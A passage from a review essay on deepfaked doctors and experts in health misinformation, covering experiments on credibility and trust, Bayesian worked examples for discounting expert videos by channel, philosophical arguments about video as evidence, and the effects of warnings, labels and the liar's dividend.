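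Popularity can also make a fake more believable. Ching and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers changed the view and follower counts shown with a deepfake on YouTube. More views made the video seem more credible, and more followers made it seem more authentic.

None of these experiments tests a fake of a doctor whom viewers already trust, though such a doctor's reputation is the most valuable thing a faker can steal. Malkoç (2026), in *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, calls the use of a real clinician's face and voice "embodied authority transfer" and says that researchers still need to confirm that it works as proposed. Lee and Hameleers deliberately used a doctor whom nobody would recognise. A direct test would give the same false claim to a famous doctor, an unknown doctor and a presenter with no medical title, and compare how many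 people believed each.

### AI presenters with accurate advice

The same techniques can make people's beliefs more accurate. *Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos* (Rani, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports a month-long field experiment with 434 women from literacy centres in Indian urban slums. Doctors, pharmacists and community health workers had told the researchers which false beliefs they encountered most, including that vaccines cause infertility, that infertility is always the woman's fault and that bleeding after the menopause is nothing to worry about.

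The researchers then made a twelve-minute video in Hindi by joining 93 AI-generated clips. For each belief, the presenter describes what a woman might have heard from her neighbours, rejects it and explains what is true. Two healthcare providers reviewed every script. The researchers made two versions, which differed only in whether the presenter looked like a woman from the local community or from the West. Of the participants, 188 watched the local-looking presenter, 162 watched the Western-looking one and 84 watched nothing.

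Interviewers asked the women about their beliefs aloud, since many could not read well, and scored the answers from −1 (full belief in the misinformation) to +1 (full rejection). The score rose by 0.12 among women who watched the local-looking presenter and by 0.06 among those who watched the other presenter. Both groups ended with scores well above those of the women who saw no video, and they kept their gains for three weeks. This is much better evidence of a lasting effect than Lee and Hameleers have for the cold water video.

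The local-looking presenter helped most with beliefs that the community reinforces, such as blaming women for infertility. Her appearance made almost no difference for gaps in medical knowledge, such as how vaccines work, and none for claims that the interviewers had not asked about before the video. The advantage of looking local therefore seems real but fairly narrow, though it may still interest people who adapt fake doctors to each country.

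The study did not include a human presenter or a plain audio recording, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the AI presenter and how much from twelve minutes of clear information. Some women may also have told the interviewer what they thought she wanted to hear. Still, the improvement makes it harder to argue that AI presenters are harmful in themselves.

### Whether belief leads to action

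Experiments offer almost no evidence about how often a fake expert leads someone to buy a product or change their treatment. None of the papers in the review by Ching and colleagues measured real behaviour, such as whether people got vaccinated. Several asked whether participants would share a video, which takes little effort. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* makes a similar point about research in which AI fabricated testimonials from patients and doctors. That research showed that software can write a testimonial, but not that anyone chose a different treatment because of one.

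The best evidence that people act on a fake expert's advice comes from individual cases, such as the patients who sought out the medicines in the Brostrøm and Perumal videos. These cases show that fake experts can affect what people do, but not how often, because journalists hear from the patients who lost money and not from the thousands of viewers who scrolled past the videos.

An experiment of the usual size would probably be too small to show whether a fake expert's video increases sales. If one viewer in 1,000 bought the product, a group of 103 people, like the one that watched Dr Jones, would have only about a one in ten chance of including a buyer. The researchers would probably conclude that the video had no effect on sales, even though the same rate would bring an affiliate hundreds of orders from a popular video.

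Average belief is also a poor guide to sales, because a seller gains much more from completely convincing a few people than from making everyone slightly less sure that cold water is safe. Answers in the cold water experiment varied somewhat more in the deepfake group than in the other two, as they would if the video had convinced a minority and left everyone else unmoved. But ratings near the bottom of a scale tend to bunch together anyway, so the difference is only weak evidence that this happened.

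Rani and colleagues cite field experiments in which people changed their behaviour after hearing from human messengers. In one, short videos sent to 25 million phones in West Bengal changed what people reported doing. A fake that viewers cannot tell from a genuine message could presumably influence them too. The effect on purchases may be smaller, though, because buying an unfamiliar supplement is a bigger step than following free advice.

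Sellers could use their referral codes to measure how many people a fake expert persuades to pay. Researchers without those records could estimate this by giving several thousand people real money to spend, offering them a harmless product and showing half of them a fake endorsement first. They would have to explain the deception afterwards.

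## How much fakes should lower belief in a video of an expert

People who know that fake doctors are common should believe videos of doctors less than they did before. How much less depends on how common fakes are where they watch and how well they can recognise a fake. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, combines these two factors.

### A worked example from South Korea

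Most counts of fake experts leave out genuine ones, so a viewer can't use them to judge how likely a given video is to be fake. A South Korean count of the 100 most viewed YouTube videos about older people's health from April 2026 includes both, with figures from the Korea Health Promotion Institute, a public body. 김 (2026), in *할머니, 건강 유튜브 봐요?"⋯AI 사용한 '가짜 의사' 영상 판친다*, reports that 42 of the videos used AI. Of these, 24 faked a doctor or another expert, whereas only six videos showed a real one.

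So six of the 30 videos with an apparent expert, or 20%, were genuine. This figure is for very popular videos on one subject in one month, and the share may be quite different elsewhere on YouTube. The article could also mean that the six real experts all appeared in videos that used AI. If so, the other 58 videos might include more real experts, which would make the true share higher than 20%.

Suppose that a viewer accepts 80% of genuine expert videos as genuine and mistakenly accepts 40% of the fakes. These rates are assumptions. The second is close to what several experiments have found, while the first is a little generous. If she watches 1,000 expert videos with the South Korean mix, 200 are genuine and 800 are fake. She accepts 160 of the genuine ones and 320 of the fakes, so a video that she accepts has a one in three chance of being genuine:

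P(genuine | accepted) = (0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.16 ÷ 0.48 = 1/3

She is twice as likely to accept a genuine video as a fake one, but she sees four fakes for every genuine video. The result depends heavily on that ratio. If the count had left out 30 real experts, 60% of the expert videos would be genuine, and 75% of the ones she accepted would be genuine.

Now suppose she watches videos on a hospital's own website, where 99% are genuine. Out of 1,000 videos, she accepts 792 genuine ones and four fakes, so a video she accepts is 99.5% likely to be genuine. She also rejects 198 genuine videos and six fakes. So even when a video there looks fake to her, it is 97% likely to be genuine, and she should usually ignore her suspicion.

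Getting better at spotting fakes would help her less than changing where she watches. Software that correctly judged 94.5% of genuine videos and 94.5% of fakes would raise the one in three chance to only 81%. To reach 95% while still accepting 80% of genuine videos, she could let through only about 1% of the fakes.

### Lowering belief by channel

General scepticism has very different effects in the two places. Suppose a scare about deepfakes makes the viewer 20 percentage points less likely to accept any video, so she accepts 60% of genuine videos and 20% of fakes. Her discernment, the gap between those two rates, is still 40 points. The table shows what happens to 1,000 expert videos in each place.

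| | YouTube mix, before | YouTube mix, after | Hospital site, before | Hospital site, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes accepted | 320 | 160 | 4 | 2 |
| Genuine videos rejected | 40 | 80 | 198 | 396 |
| Total mistakes | 360 | 240 | 202 | 398 |
| Chance that an accepted video is genuine | 33% | 43% | 99.5% | 99.7% |

With the YouTube mix of genuine and fake videos, being more sceptical of every video cuts her mistakes by a third. On the hospital's site it nearly doubles them, because almost all the videos there are genuine and she rejects more of them. She would do best to become more sceptical only on YouTube.

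How much a viewer lowers her belief should depend on the channel through which the advice reaches her, not on the speaker's profession. Fake doctors on YouTube give her no reason to doubt the doctor in her local clinic, who is certainly real and whose advice is as good as before. If she concludes that doctors in general have become unreliable, she is applying YouTube's share of fakes to a place that has none. She does have to be sure which channel she is using, since the sellers who used the Taiwanese doctor Da-Wen Lu's name also had websites.

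The subject of a video matters as well as the channel. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, asks when fakes prevent people from gaining knowledge from genuine material. Fakes may not need to exist to do this. Harris imagines a genuine video of a politician using a slur, which comes to light just as his rivals are about to make a fake of him doing the same. They drop the plan, but viewers could very easily have been fooled. Still, the mere ability to make fakes does not seem enough to prevent knowledge, since people have always been able to lie and listeners still learn things from one another.

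Harris concludes that how much fakes should lower belief in a video depends on how likely convincing fakes are to exist in that particular environment, which is partly affected by whether anyone has a motive to make them. Someone might well fake a video of a politician using a slur, but hardly anyone would bother to fake one of a politician saying a platitude. By the same reasoning, a viewer should be more suspicious of a doctor who recommends a particular capsule than of one on the same channel who recommends a daily walk.

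People who stick to trusted channels miss true things that appear elsewhere. Harris also points out that checking takes time, and that people who know how much work it involves may not look into a subject at all.

The table treats every mistake as equally bad, which is rarely true. Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, compare the problem to one faced by an insect that cannot tell real flowers from mimics that have no pollen. If a wasted visit does little harm, the insect should keep visiting flowers even if most are mimics. If the mimics are carnivorous, a few may be enough to make visiting flowers a bad idea.

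If a video has a one in three chance of being genuine, following its advice makes sense only if the benefit when it is genuine is more than twice the harm when it is fake. Advice to take a daily walk could pass that test, but advice to stop using glaucoma drops would not, because a patient who follows a fake could go blind.

### Genuine experts who are wrong

So far the calculation has covered only whether the expert really made the video. The viewer also wants to know whether the claim is true, and real experts make mistakes. Suppose that genuine experts are right 90% of the time and fakes 20% of the time, since a faker may mix in some sound advice. The chance that a claim in an accepted video is true is then:

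P(true) = P(genuine) × 0.9 + P(fake) × 0.2

The chance that the expert's claim is right is 43% for a video with the YouTube mix and almost 90% for one on the hospital's site. Better website security cannot raise the hospital figure above 90%, because the experts themselves are right only 90% of the time. A viewer who wants more certainty needs a second expert who has looked at the question independently.

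Many philosophers deny that a high probability of being right is always enough for knowledge. They would say that someone with one ticket in a huge lottery doesn't know she will lose, even though she is almost certain to. Duncan Pritchard explains such cases by holding that a belief isn't knowledge if it could easily have been wrong, however small the probability of error. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* argues that he cannot answer worries about deepfakes simply by saying that viewers rarely meet a good one, because his theory is designed not to rely on low probabilities. This affects what a viewer can claim to know, but the probability is usually enough for deciding whether to take a pill.

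### What video loses when fakes are cheap

The South Korean example takes the share of fakes as given. In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), the philosopher Don Fallis considers how growth in that share affects video as evidence, and argues that videos now carry less information than they used to.

His argument starts from a definition. A video carries the information that something happened if such a video is more likely to exist when the thing happened than when it did not. The amount of information depends on this ratio:

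P(video | it happened) ÷ P(video | it did not happen)

The next premise is that the ratio used to be very large. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) explains that people trusted video partly because faking it took so much time and money, unlike making a sketch or telling a lie. Deepfakes increase the denominator, so the ratio shrinks. Fallis equates the amount of information in a video with its reliability as evidence and concludes that viewers have less reason to believe what they see.

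For example, suppose that a professor who recommends a supplement has a 50% chance of appearing in a video about it, and that one who doesn't has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in a fake. The video is then 500 times as likely to exist if he recommends the supplement as if he doesn't. A viewer who thought there was a 1% chance that he recommends it should be about 83% confident after seeing the video. If cheap software raises the chance of a fake to 1 in 20, the video is only 10 times as likely, and her confidence should be about 9%.

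If viewers can't tell fake videos from genuine ones, they should lower their belief in both by the same amount. Fallis compares deepfakes to harmless snakes that have evolved the stripes of the venomous coral snake. These mimics make the stripes a less reliable sign of venom, even though the coral snakes have not changed.

Atencia-Linares and Artiga accept that deepfakes reduce the information in videos but deny that the threat is serious. They point out that most animal signals stay informative despite a good deal of mimicry, for several reasons. Sender and receiver may both want the receiver to know the truth, as when a hungry chick begs its parent for food. Some signals are also hard to fake, and some animals punish cheats. They argue that photographs and videos have similar protection. People who share family pictures or rent out a flat online mostly want to show what things look like,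 a convincing fake takes more work than a genuine recording, and newspapers punish photographers who manipulate their pictures.

The claim that deepfakes are hard to make is out of date. In 2022 they could write that a convincing one required editing skills, a powerful computer and a lot of good footage. By 2026 the fact-checkers at Maldita needed only minutes and an online service to make a fake video of John Mearsheimer discussing Ukraine in Spanish. The other protections still exist, but only in some places. A hospital wants its patients to be well informed and would suffer if it published fakes. Someone who earns commission through an anonymous account has no such interest and can open another account after a ban. Their reply is therefore a good reason to keep trusting the hospital's site, but little reason to trust videos on YouTube.

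They also argue that fakers need people to keep trusting video, since a fake is useless if nobody believes recordings. This is true of fakers as a group, but a single faker has no reason to stop, because holding back would hardly affect the public's trust and would lose him all his sales.

### Recordings as a check on what people say

Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, worries less about people believing fakes than about people distrusting every recording. Her argument has roughly five steps:

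1. People can reasonably take others at their word partly because a speaker who lies, or who talks confidently about things he doesn't understand, risks his reputation.
2. Recordings increase that risk. They expose particular lies, as the White House tapes exposed Richard Nixon's part in the Watergate cover-up. They also make people more careful in general, because anyone who describes a public event knows that a camera may have been running.
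3. Recordings can do this because they do not depend on anyone's word. Someone who doubts a witness can watch the film and, in effect, see the event for herself.
4. Once deepfakes are good and common, people can reasonably dispute any recording.
5. A disputed recording is worth only as much as the word of whoever supplied it, so it can no longer settle whether somebody else is telling the truth.

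Rini calls recordings an "epistemic backstop" because they give speakers a reason to be honest and careful, and listeners a reason to trust them. She expects a series of public quarrels over disputed recordings to weaken both reasons.

Her argument applies in an unusual way to videos of experts, because the viewer relies on the expert's word for the medical claim and on the recording as evidence that the expert made it. If recordings become a kind of testimony too, the viewer has to rely on two people. In the menopause video, an anonymous TikTok account in effect told viewers that David Taylor-Robinson had recommended a probiotic to them.

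Rini gives several reasons why deepfakes might make people stop trusting video, even though trust in photographs survived a very long history of alteration. Video feels more like real life than a photograph does. Deepfakes are also quick to make, so a liar can produce a second recording to support the first. She recalls a 2016 case in which Donald Trump's campaign denied that its manager had grabbed a reporter and said no camera had captured it. Reporters found two videos from different angles, which were convincing because nobody could have faked both in time. Fakers may also produce so many deepfakes that people give up trying to sort real videos from fake ones. And people may have kept trusting photographs after Photoshop only because they could ask to see a video of the same event, whereas nothing similar can back up a video.

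The fourth step of her argument is more plausible now than it was in 2020. The fifth is the weakest, because people can dispute a recording and still find evidence that settles the matter. Recordings helped to expose several fakes of scientists. Full Fact traced the conference footage behind the fake of Taylor-Robinson, and a genuine television interview contradicted the fake of Christian Drosten. But these originals were useful partly because people knew their source, and the same footage uploaded anonymously would have been much weaker evidence.

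### Faked photographs before AI

Joshua Habgood-Coote, a philosopher at the University of Leeds, thinks recordings have always depended on people in this way. In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (2023), he objects to Rini's third step. Rini contrasts seeing something for oneself with taking one person's word for it, but Habgood-Coote sees another possibility. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on no particular person, but does rely on the people who design, make and maintain thermometers to do their jobs properly. He thinks people who watch a recording similarly rely on a practice of filming, editing and publishing, and on the social norms that keep it honest.

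His next premise is that people often broke those norms. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold pictures of supposed ghosts, a New York newspaper asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" Two years later, Eugène Appert made pictures of atrocities by the Paris Commune by photographing actors and pasting the heads of real communards onto their bodies. Film-makers used toy boats to recreate naval battles from the Spanish-American War of 1898.

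Habgood-Coote concludes that deepfakes make an imperfect practice worse but do not change what kind of evidence a recording is. Anyone who thinks deepfakes make it impossible to gain knowledge from video would also have to say that nobody could learn anything from photographs in the nineteenth century. He adds that the problem with photographs shrank largely because norms changed. By the late 1890s journalists had turned "fake" from a neutral word for a technique into an insult. Press photographers later built a reputation for honesty by treating manipulation as a disgrace.

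He does not claim that deepfakes are harmless. He thinks the useful question is how to design better norms for making and sharing recordings, and suggests measures such as removing the financial incentives for harmful deepfakes.

Part of his case rests on most deepfakes being obviously clumsy, as he could describe them in 2023. That no longer holds, but his main argument doesn't need it. A bigger difficulty is that professional shame worked on photographers who had names and employers. Nobody can shame the owner of an account like @better_healthy_life without knowing who he is, so the platform has to enforce the norm. After a member of parliament raised the South Korean figures, Google's Korean office reviewed 100 videos on 51 channels. It closed ten channels, which removed 31 videos. It also added missing AI labels to 13 videos and stopped ten from earning money. This shows that a platform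 can enforce such norms, but here it acted after a politician complained about videos that were already among the most viewed on their subject.

Fallis and Habgood-Coote disagree less than their titles suggest. Both accept that fakes make a video weaker evidence, and the South Korean example shows that the effect can range from tiny to huge depending on the place. Rini and Habgood-Coote disagree more deeply, about where the authority of recordings comes from. If recordings once had an authority of their own, deepfakes could destroy something that better-run institutions would struggle to replace. If that authority always came from norms, people can rebuild it where it has failed, and it may never have failed on the hospital's site.

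### Judging arguments without speakers

Yanis Varoufakis, the economist who found hundreds of fakes of himself online, has suggested more radically that if viewers can no longer verify who is speaking, they might have to judge what the speaker says on its merits. He connects this with *isegoria*, an ideal of Athenian democracy. People usually translate the word as equality of speech, but he takes it to mean a right to have one's views judged seriously, regardless of who one is or how well one phrases them.

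There are good reasons for audiences to ignore who is speaking. Impersonating an expert would become pointless, because a fake of a Liverpool professor would be no more persuasive than a stranger reading the same script. People would also stop being swayed by traits of the speaker that have nothing to do with the truth. In the German experiment with AI presenters, people rated male presenters as more expert than female ones who read the same script. Unknown people with good arguments might also get attention that now goes to celebrities.

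The proposal works best when viewers already have what they need to assess the argument. If a fake Varoufakis argues that a government has contradicted itself, viewers can compare the government's two statements and decide whether the argument is right. It makes no difference whether Varoufakis, an impersonator or a chatbot noticed it.

Laypeople cannot check most expert advice themselves. If a doctor says that a drug damages the kidneys and cites three trials, a layperson usually cannot tell whether the trials were large enough, whether they measured the right thing or whether a fourth trial found the opposite. This problem led Hardwig and Goldman to ask when people may rely on experts.

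If the viewer cannot judge the evidence and must ignore who is speaking, she can only go by how convincing the argument sounds. A language model can easily produce convincing-sounding arguments for either side of the question, so ignoring speakers could make her easier to mislead.

Some claims are also evidence only because of who makes them. If Varoufakis describes what another finance minister told him in private, his account is evidence because he was there, but the same account from a stranger would be only a rumour.

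Viewers would still need to know who was speaking even if, as a defender of the proposal could suggest, specialists examined the arguments in public and laypeople followed their verdict. That arrangement is sensible, and it is roughly how science works, but a faker could impersonate the specialists too.

A more modest version of the proposal withstands these objections. A viewer can treat an expert video from an unknown account like an unsigned note. She gives no weight to the speaker's face or title, but if the argument interests her, she checks it with a source she has reason to trust. For example, if a video claims that metformin is not enough for her diabetes, she could ask her pharmacist whether that is true. She would still be relying on expert testimony, but from her pharmacist rather than the apparent expert in the video.

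This takes time and requires access to somebody who knows the answer, which not everyone has. *The deepfake era has begun*, a discussion with Varoufakis that UnHerd published in December 2025, considers as one possible future a return to something like the Middle Ages, in which only an elite has good information and everyone else has to sort through fabrications. Varoufakis doubts that better judgement by audiences will be enough. He argues that because the technology companies own the platforms, they can certify their own speech as authentic while everyone else's gets lost among the fakes.

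## Whether fakes make people doubt genuine experts

Someone who learns that a video of a professor was fake might think less of the professor, trust professors less in general, or become warier of videos. Since the professor did nothing wrong, only becoming warier of videos makes much sense, and only on channels where fakes are common.

Doctors worry about all three. Some fear for their own reputations, while Wei-Ming Chen, the hospital superintendent in Taipei, fears that viewers will decide doctors in general are unreliable. Nearly all the experiments use politicians and news, so most conclusions about doctors and scientists are indirect.

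### Doubt about the person in the fake

The best evidence on reputations comes from *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), a *Communication Research* study of more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. The researchers showed people either a genuine political speech or a deepfake and followed them for about a week in 2021 (Petrova, 2026, *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*). In the American deepfake, Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the rioters who had broken into the US Capitol. In the Dutch one, Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, gave an extreme speech against immigrants.

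Participants found the deepfakes far less believable than the genuine speeches, but still thought less of Pelosi and Buma after watching the deepfakes. Their views on the issues did not change. Ratings fell most among people who had supported the politicians, mostly because opponents had already rated them very low.

Some of the damage seems not to depend on believing the fakes. Participants who read a fact-check straight after the video believed it even less, but their opinion of the politician did not recover. This result counts against a simpler explanation that would fit the averages alone, in which a minority believed the fakes and everyone else ignored them. Perhaps people who have watched a fake video of Pelosi praising rioters keep an unpleasant association with her even when they know she never did it.

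An absurd fake may even do more damage than a subtle one. In another experiment with 1,187 people in the same two countries, viewers found a deepfake of a politician saying plausible things much more credible than deepfakes with implausible words, but the implausible deepfakes harmed the politician more. If this applies to doctors, the fake in which Jonathan Shaw calls colleagues "idiots" could hurt the real Shaw more than a fake polite endorsement would, even if fewer people believed it.

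The damage to Pelosi and Buma had largely faded by the end of the week. That is reassuring about a single fake, but American participants who saw the Pelosi video twice thought even less of her than those who saw it once. Fakes of a popular television doctor can reappear within a day of their removal, so people may see new ones before the damage from earlier ones has faded.

Faking a person's words can do harm even without video. Hedrih reports that the Irish student's homemade deepfakes were not consistently more effective than the same false stories in plain text. In two further experiments, with 874 and 733 participants, genuine footage edited or put in a misleading context was no more credible than false text or still images, and false stories in general could lower support for a politician. AI may affect victims mainly by greatly increasing the number of fakes.

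It is unclear how far these results apply to experts. Participants rated politicians whom they already liked or disliked, whereas most viewers have no opinion of a Liverpool professor until they see a fake video of him selling a probiotic. They may therefore have no better opinion of him to return to when the memory of the video fades. On the other hand, he has no existing supporters who could come to think less of him. *Experiencing Deceptive AI*, a qualitative study of people who fell victim to deepfake fraud, found that they more readily believed impersonations of people they knew moderately well, and checked them less often. Viewers know many television doctors about that well. Victims were often left confused and less trusting, but a study of victims cannot show how common such damage is among viewers in general.

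### Doubt about recordings

Research on whether deepfakes make people doubt recordings began with a 2020 British experiment. It used a well-known video in which Barack Obama seems to insult Donald Trump before the comedian Jordan Peele reveals that he is supplying the voice. The researchers showed 2,005 people either the full video or one of two shorter versions without the reveal, then asked whether Obama had ever used the insult.

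The shortened versions did not deceive more people than the full video. About 15% of those who watched the four-second version and 16% of those who watched the 26-second version said yes, compared with 17% of those who saw the full video. But more viewers of the shortened versions were unsure (35% and 37%, compared with 28%). People who were unsure trusted news on social media less, so the researchers concluded that deepfakes can lower trust in that news by making people uncertain.

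The estimated effect on trust is tiny. The shortened versions made people about 8.5 percentage points more likely to be unsure, and unsure people scored 0.175 points lower on a four-point scale of trust. Multiplying the two gives:

0.085 × 0.175 ≈ 0.015 points

Any other effect of the shortened versions on trust was close to zero, so their viewers trusted social media news about as much as viewers of the full video did. The evidence that uncertainty lowers trust is also weaker than the experiment's other evidence, because the researchers could randomly assign videos but not uncertainty. Everyone saw a deepfake of some kind, so there was no comparison with people who saw none. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an unexplained fake leaves people unsure about what happened, but it does little to show that seeing deepfakes makes people trust the news less.

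*After Deception* (Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou, 2024) tested what happens when people find out that a deepfake has fooled them. The researchers gave 951 people in Germany a genuine or fake item as audio, ordinary video or 360-degree video. After the fakes were revealed, people who had received one found media less credible, whatever the format. People who had received a genuine item did not find media less credible, but they too became less confident that they could tell real media from fake.

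This experiment measured how credible people found recordings and how much they trusted their own judgement. It did not test whether they became better at telling real from fake, so the results could reflect either healthy caution or general scepticism. Lower confidence might even be an improvement, since most people are not very good at spotting fakes.

The German result suggests that a fake makes people doubt recordings mainly when somebody exposes it. A viewer who never learns that the menopause video was fake has no reason to become warier of the next one. When fact-checkers and hospitals expose a fake, they may therefore make some people doubt genuine videos too. They still have to expose it when patients would otherwise stop using their glaucoma drops. The British experiment suggests that how they do this matters, because people who saw the trick explained within the video were less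 unsure than people who did not.

Outside experiments, it is hard to tell how much of people's distrust comes from deepfakes. In *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), a British survey, 30% of respondents had little or no trust that online audio and video were genuine, 65% trusted them somewhat and 5% trusted them very much. A single survey cannot show whether these figures have changed. "Somewhat" is also a reasonable answer to a question that covers both a hospital's website and an anonymous TikTok account.

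### Warnings, lessons and labels

People hear about deepfakes far more often than they knowingly see one. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two American experiments from 2020 that tested the effect of a simple warning about them. In the first, which had 1,396 participants, an actor played a politician who wanted to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half the participants saw the genuine recording and half saw a deepfake version. Half of each group also read a warning, placed above the video, that computers can now convincingly make people appear to say things they never said.

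Participants then rated how far they agreed that the video was a deepfake, on a scale from −3 to 3. The warning raised suspicion of the deepfake by 0.5 points and of the genuine recording by 0.73 points. The difference could easily be due to chance, but if the warning had helped participants tell fake from genuine, it should have raised suspicion of the deepfake more than suspicion of the genuine recording.

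The second experiment used only a genuine video, in which the Republican politician Mitt Romney promised in 2002 to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The researchers analysed the answers of 1,925 people who knew he was a Republican and might therefore find the promise surprising. The table compares their answers with those of people who saw the deepfake in the first experiment.

| "This video is a deepfake" | Deepfake, no warning | Deepfake, warning | Genuine Romney video, no warning | Genuine Romney video, warning |
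|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 24% | 35% | 24% | 35% |
| Neither agreed nor disagreed | 32% | 39% | 46% | 41% |
| Disagreed | 44% | 26% | 30% | 25% |

The warning made people more sceptical of videos in general. They became about ten percentage points more likely to call a video fake, whether or not it was. They were also 14 points less likely to say that Romney had ever supported access to abortion, so the warning affected what they learned. A warning about fake doctors could likewise stop a patient from learning something true from a real doctor.

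The experiments probably exaggerate the effect of a single warning. Some participants may have taken a warning directly above a video as a hint about that video, whereas people might see a news report about deepfakes days before they next watch a video of a doctor. But people see such reports many times, and nobody knows whether the effects add up.

The first experiment also suggests why the warning did not help. Participants who had read no warning could not tell the deepfake from the genuine recording, so a more alert viewer would probably have noticed little. If the videos look the same, a warning alone cannot help viewers tell them apart, and they need to know where the video came from.

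Longer lessons about AI can have the same problem. For *Echoes of Doubt* (2025), Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues divided 897 Canadian adults into three groups in November 2023. One group watched a two-minute video about using ChatGPT and Midjourney, an image generator, to invent a news story in which a court convicts Vladimir Putin of war crimes. Another watched a similar video about using the same tools for art, including a poem. The third watched nothing. Everyone then judged whether the events in eight news items, four genuine and four faked with AI, had really happened.

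Participants who learned about invented news had 16% higher odds of calling an item false than those who watched nothing, whether the item was genuine or fake. Those who watched the art lesson fell between the other two groups and did not differ significantly from either. On an index of people's ability to tell true from false, where 0 means no ability, the group that learned about invented news averaged 0.14 and the group that watched nothing averaged 0.12. This ability did not differ significantly among the three groups.

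Tulin and colleagues also found only modest evidence of general scepticism. Their main analysis seems to treat each person's eight answers as if they came from eight people, which makes a chance difference look more reliable than it is. When the researchers calculated each person's overall tendency to answer "false", the groups did not differ significantly. This weakness does not affect their finding that the lesson failed to improve discernment.

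The lesson contained no advice on how to spot a fake, and many viewers said it had scared them. Training that includes such advice may do better. Ternovski and colleagues cite experiments in which such training helped people somewhat, though the benefit depended on the viewer and the deepfake.

*Seeing Isn’t Believing* (Miotto, Priante and Li, 2025) reports that labels on deepfakes can also harm reliable sources, even though labels seem more precise than warnings because they show people which item to doubt. People in the online experiment usually found news from reliable sources more credible, and were therefore more willing to share it. Plausible deepfakes weakened this advantage, especially when labelled. A separate analysis of real posts found that labels and similar measures did not change how much people engaged with the deepfakes.

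People distinguished less between reliable sources and others, which is worse than general scepticism. If the same happens with medical videos, a label on a fake doctor could make viewers doubt the real doctor in the next video. Platforms should probably label fakes anyway, because a label may stop some viewers from following dangerous advice. Removing the fake would avoid the problem.

### Disowning a genuine recording

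If people know that recordings can be faked, someone caught on a genuine one can claim it is fake. Researchers call the benefit of making this claim the liar's dividend. Others may also make the claim on someone's behalf. In January 2021, for example, some of Donald Trump's supporters suggested that a video in which he conceded the election was a deepfake, although he had posted it himself.

Five experiments with 15,287 Americans in 2021 and 2022 tested whether politicians benefit from dismissing true stories as misinformation. Participants read or watched a genuine story about one of four politicians who had said something offensive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, some participants then read a statement, written by the researchers, in which the politician called the story misinformation, while others saw no response.

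The false claims raised support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with silence when the story was written. In the first experiment, they reduced the share of people who opposed the politician from about 44% to about 33%. Support rose in only one of the four tests with video, and in that test the politician had also blamed opponents. In a further experiment, fact-checking removed the benefit.

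In *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel suspected that the tactic had failed with the videos partly because some participants had seen them before. In early 2024, they showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech. Few participants were likely to know either politician. Participants learned that the politician was allegedly drunk, then read either an apology or a statement that the video was a deepfake.

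On a scale from 1 to 7, people who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership at about 4.2, compared with 3.0 for those who read the apology. The first group also thought it more likely that somebody had manipulated the video. But the comparison makes the lie look more effective than it was, because a politician who apologises has admitted to being drunk at work. In the researchers' analysis, greater suspicion of the video explained only about a sixth of the difference in ratings. The experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent, so it cannot show how much of the rest arose because the apology lowered ratings.

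So people can be persuaded to doubt a genuine video of a stranger, but how much the stranger gains is uncertain. No experiment seems to have tested this with a doctor or scientist. In one related case from business, according to the encyclopaedia article *Liar's dividend*, Tesla's lawyers argued that a court could not use Elon Musk's past statements about the safety of self-driving cars because they might be deepfakes.

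A doctor who took money to praise a supplement on video could respond to patients' complaints by claiming the video was an AI fake. That would sound more plausible from him than from most politicians, because so many other doctors have been faked. Most viewers would know as little about him as the German students knew about the American politicians.

The excuse would work less well for many other things that experts say, because other people can confirm them. A lecture has an audience, a journal article has editors and often co-authors, and a television interview has a presenter. Armin Wolf could confirm that the interview with Christian Drosten was fake, and a presenter could also confirm that an interview was real. The excuse would be most likely to work for a short clip that only the doctor and the seller knew about, and even then there might be a record of the payment.

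False denials would also hurt honest experts. As an invented example, suppose that 98 of every 100 recordings doctors disown are fake, so a patient can be 98% sure that a denial is true. If doctors also disown 20 more recordings that are genuine, 98 of the 120 are fake and she can be only 82% sure. In this way, a small number of liars could weaken denial, the main defence that Taylor-Robinson and other victims have.

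Honest denials may already help victims less than they hope. The American participants did not know the politicians were lying, but still gave them little credit for calling a video fake. A doctor who truthfully says a video is a deepfake might get the same reaction.

Sellers could use the tactic against genuine experts too. If a real professor makes a video warning that a capsule is useless, the seller could call the video a deepfake, and customers who have already bought the capsule may want to believe this. An honest mistake can have a similar effect. Ternovski and colleagues describe how police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of making a deepfake of teenage cheerleaders vaping. Forensic experts later found no sign of manipulation, and the officer who arrested her said he had relied on his "naked eye".

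### Doubt about doctors and scientists in general

No experiment seems to have measured whether seeing fake doctors or scientists makes people trust the whole profession less. As late as August 2026, Malkoç hypothesized that repeated exposure to deepfakes lowers trust in clinicians and makes people less likely to seek care, especially where trust is already low, but left this for others to test.

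Malkoç cites a survey of 5,041 American adults in which people who reported seeing a lot of health misinformation on social media had 1.66 times the odds of reporting low trust in the health care system. If 20% of other people had low trust, for example, about 29% of this group would. However, the survey asked about misinformation of every kind, and distrust could lead people to report more misinformation. People who distrust the health system may spend more time with its critics online, and they may count official advice as misinformation.

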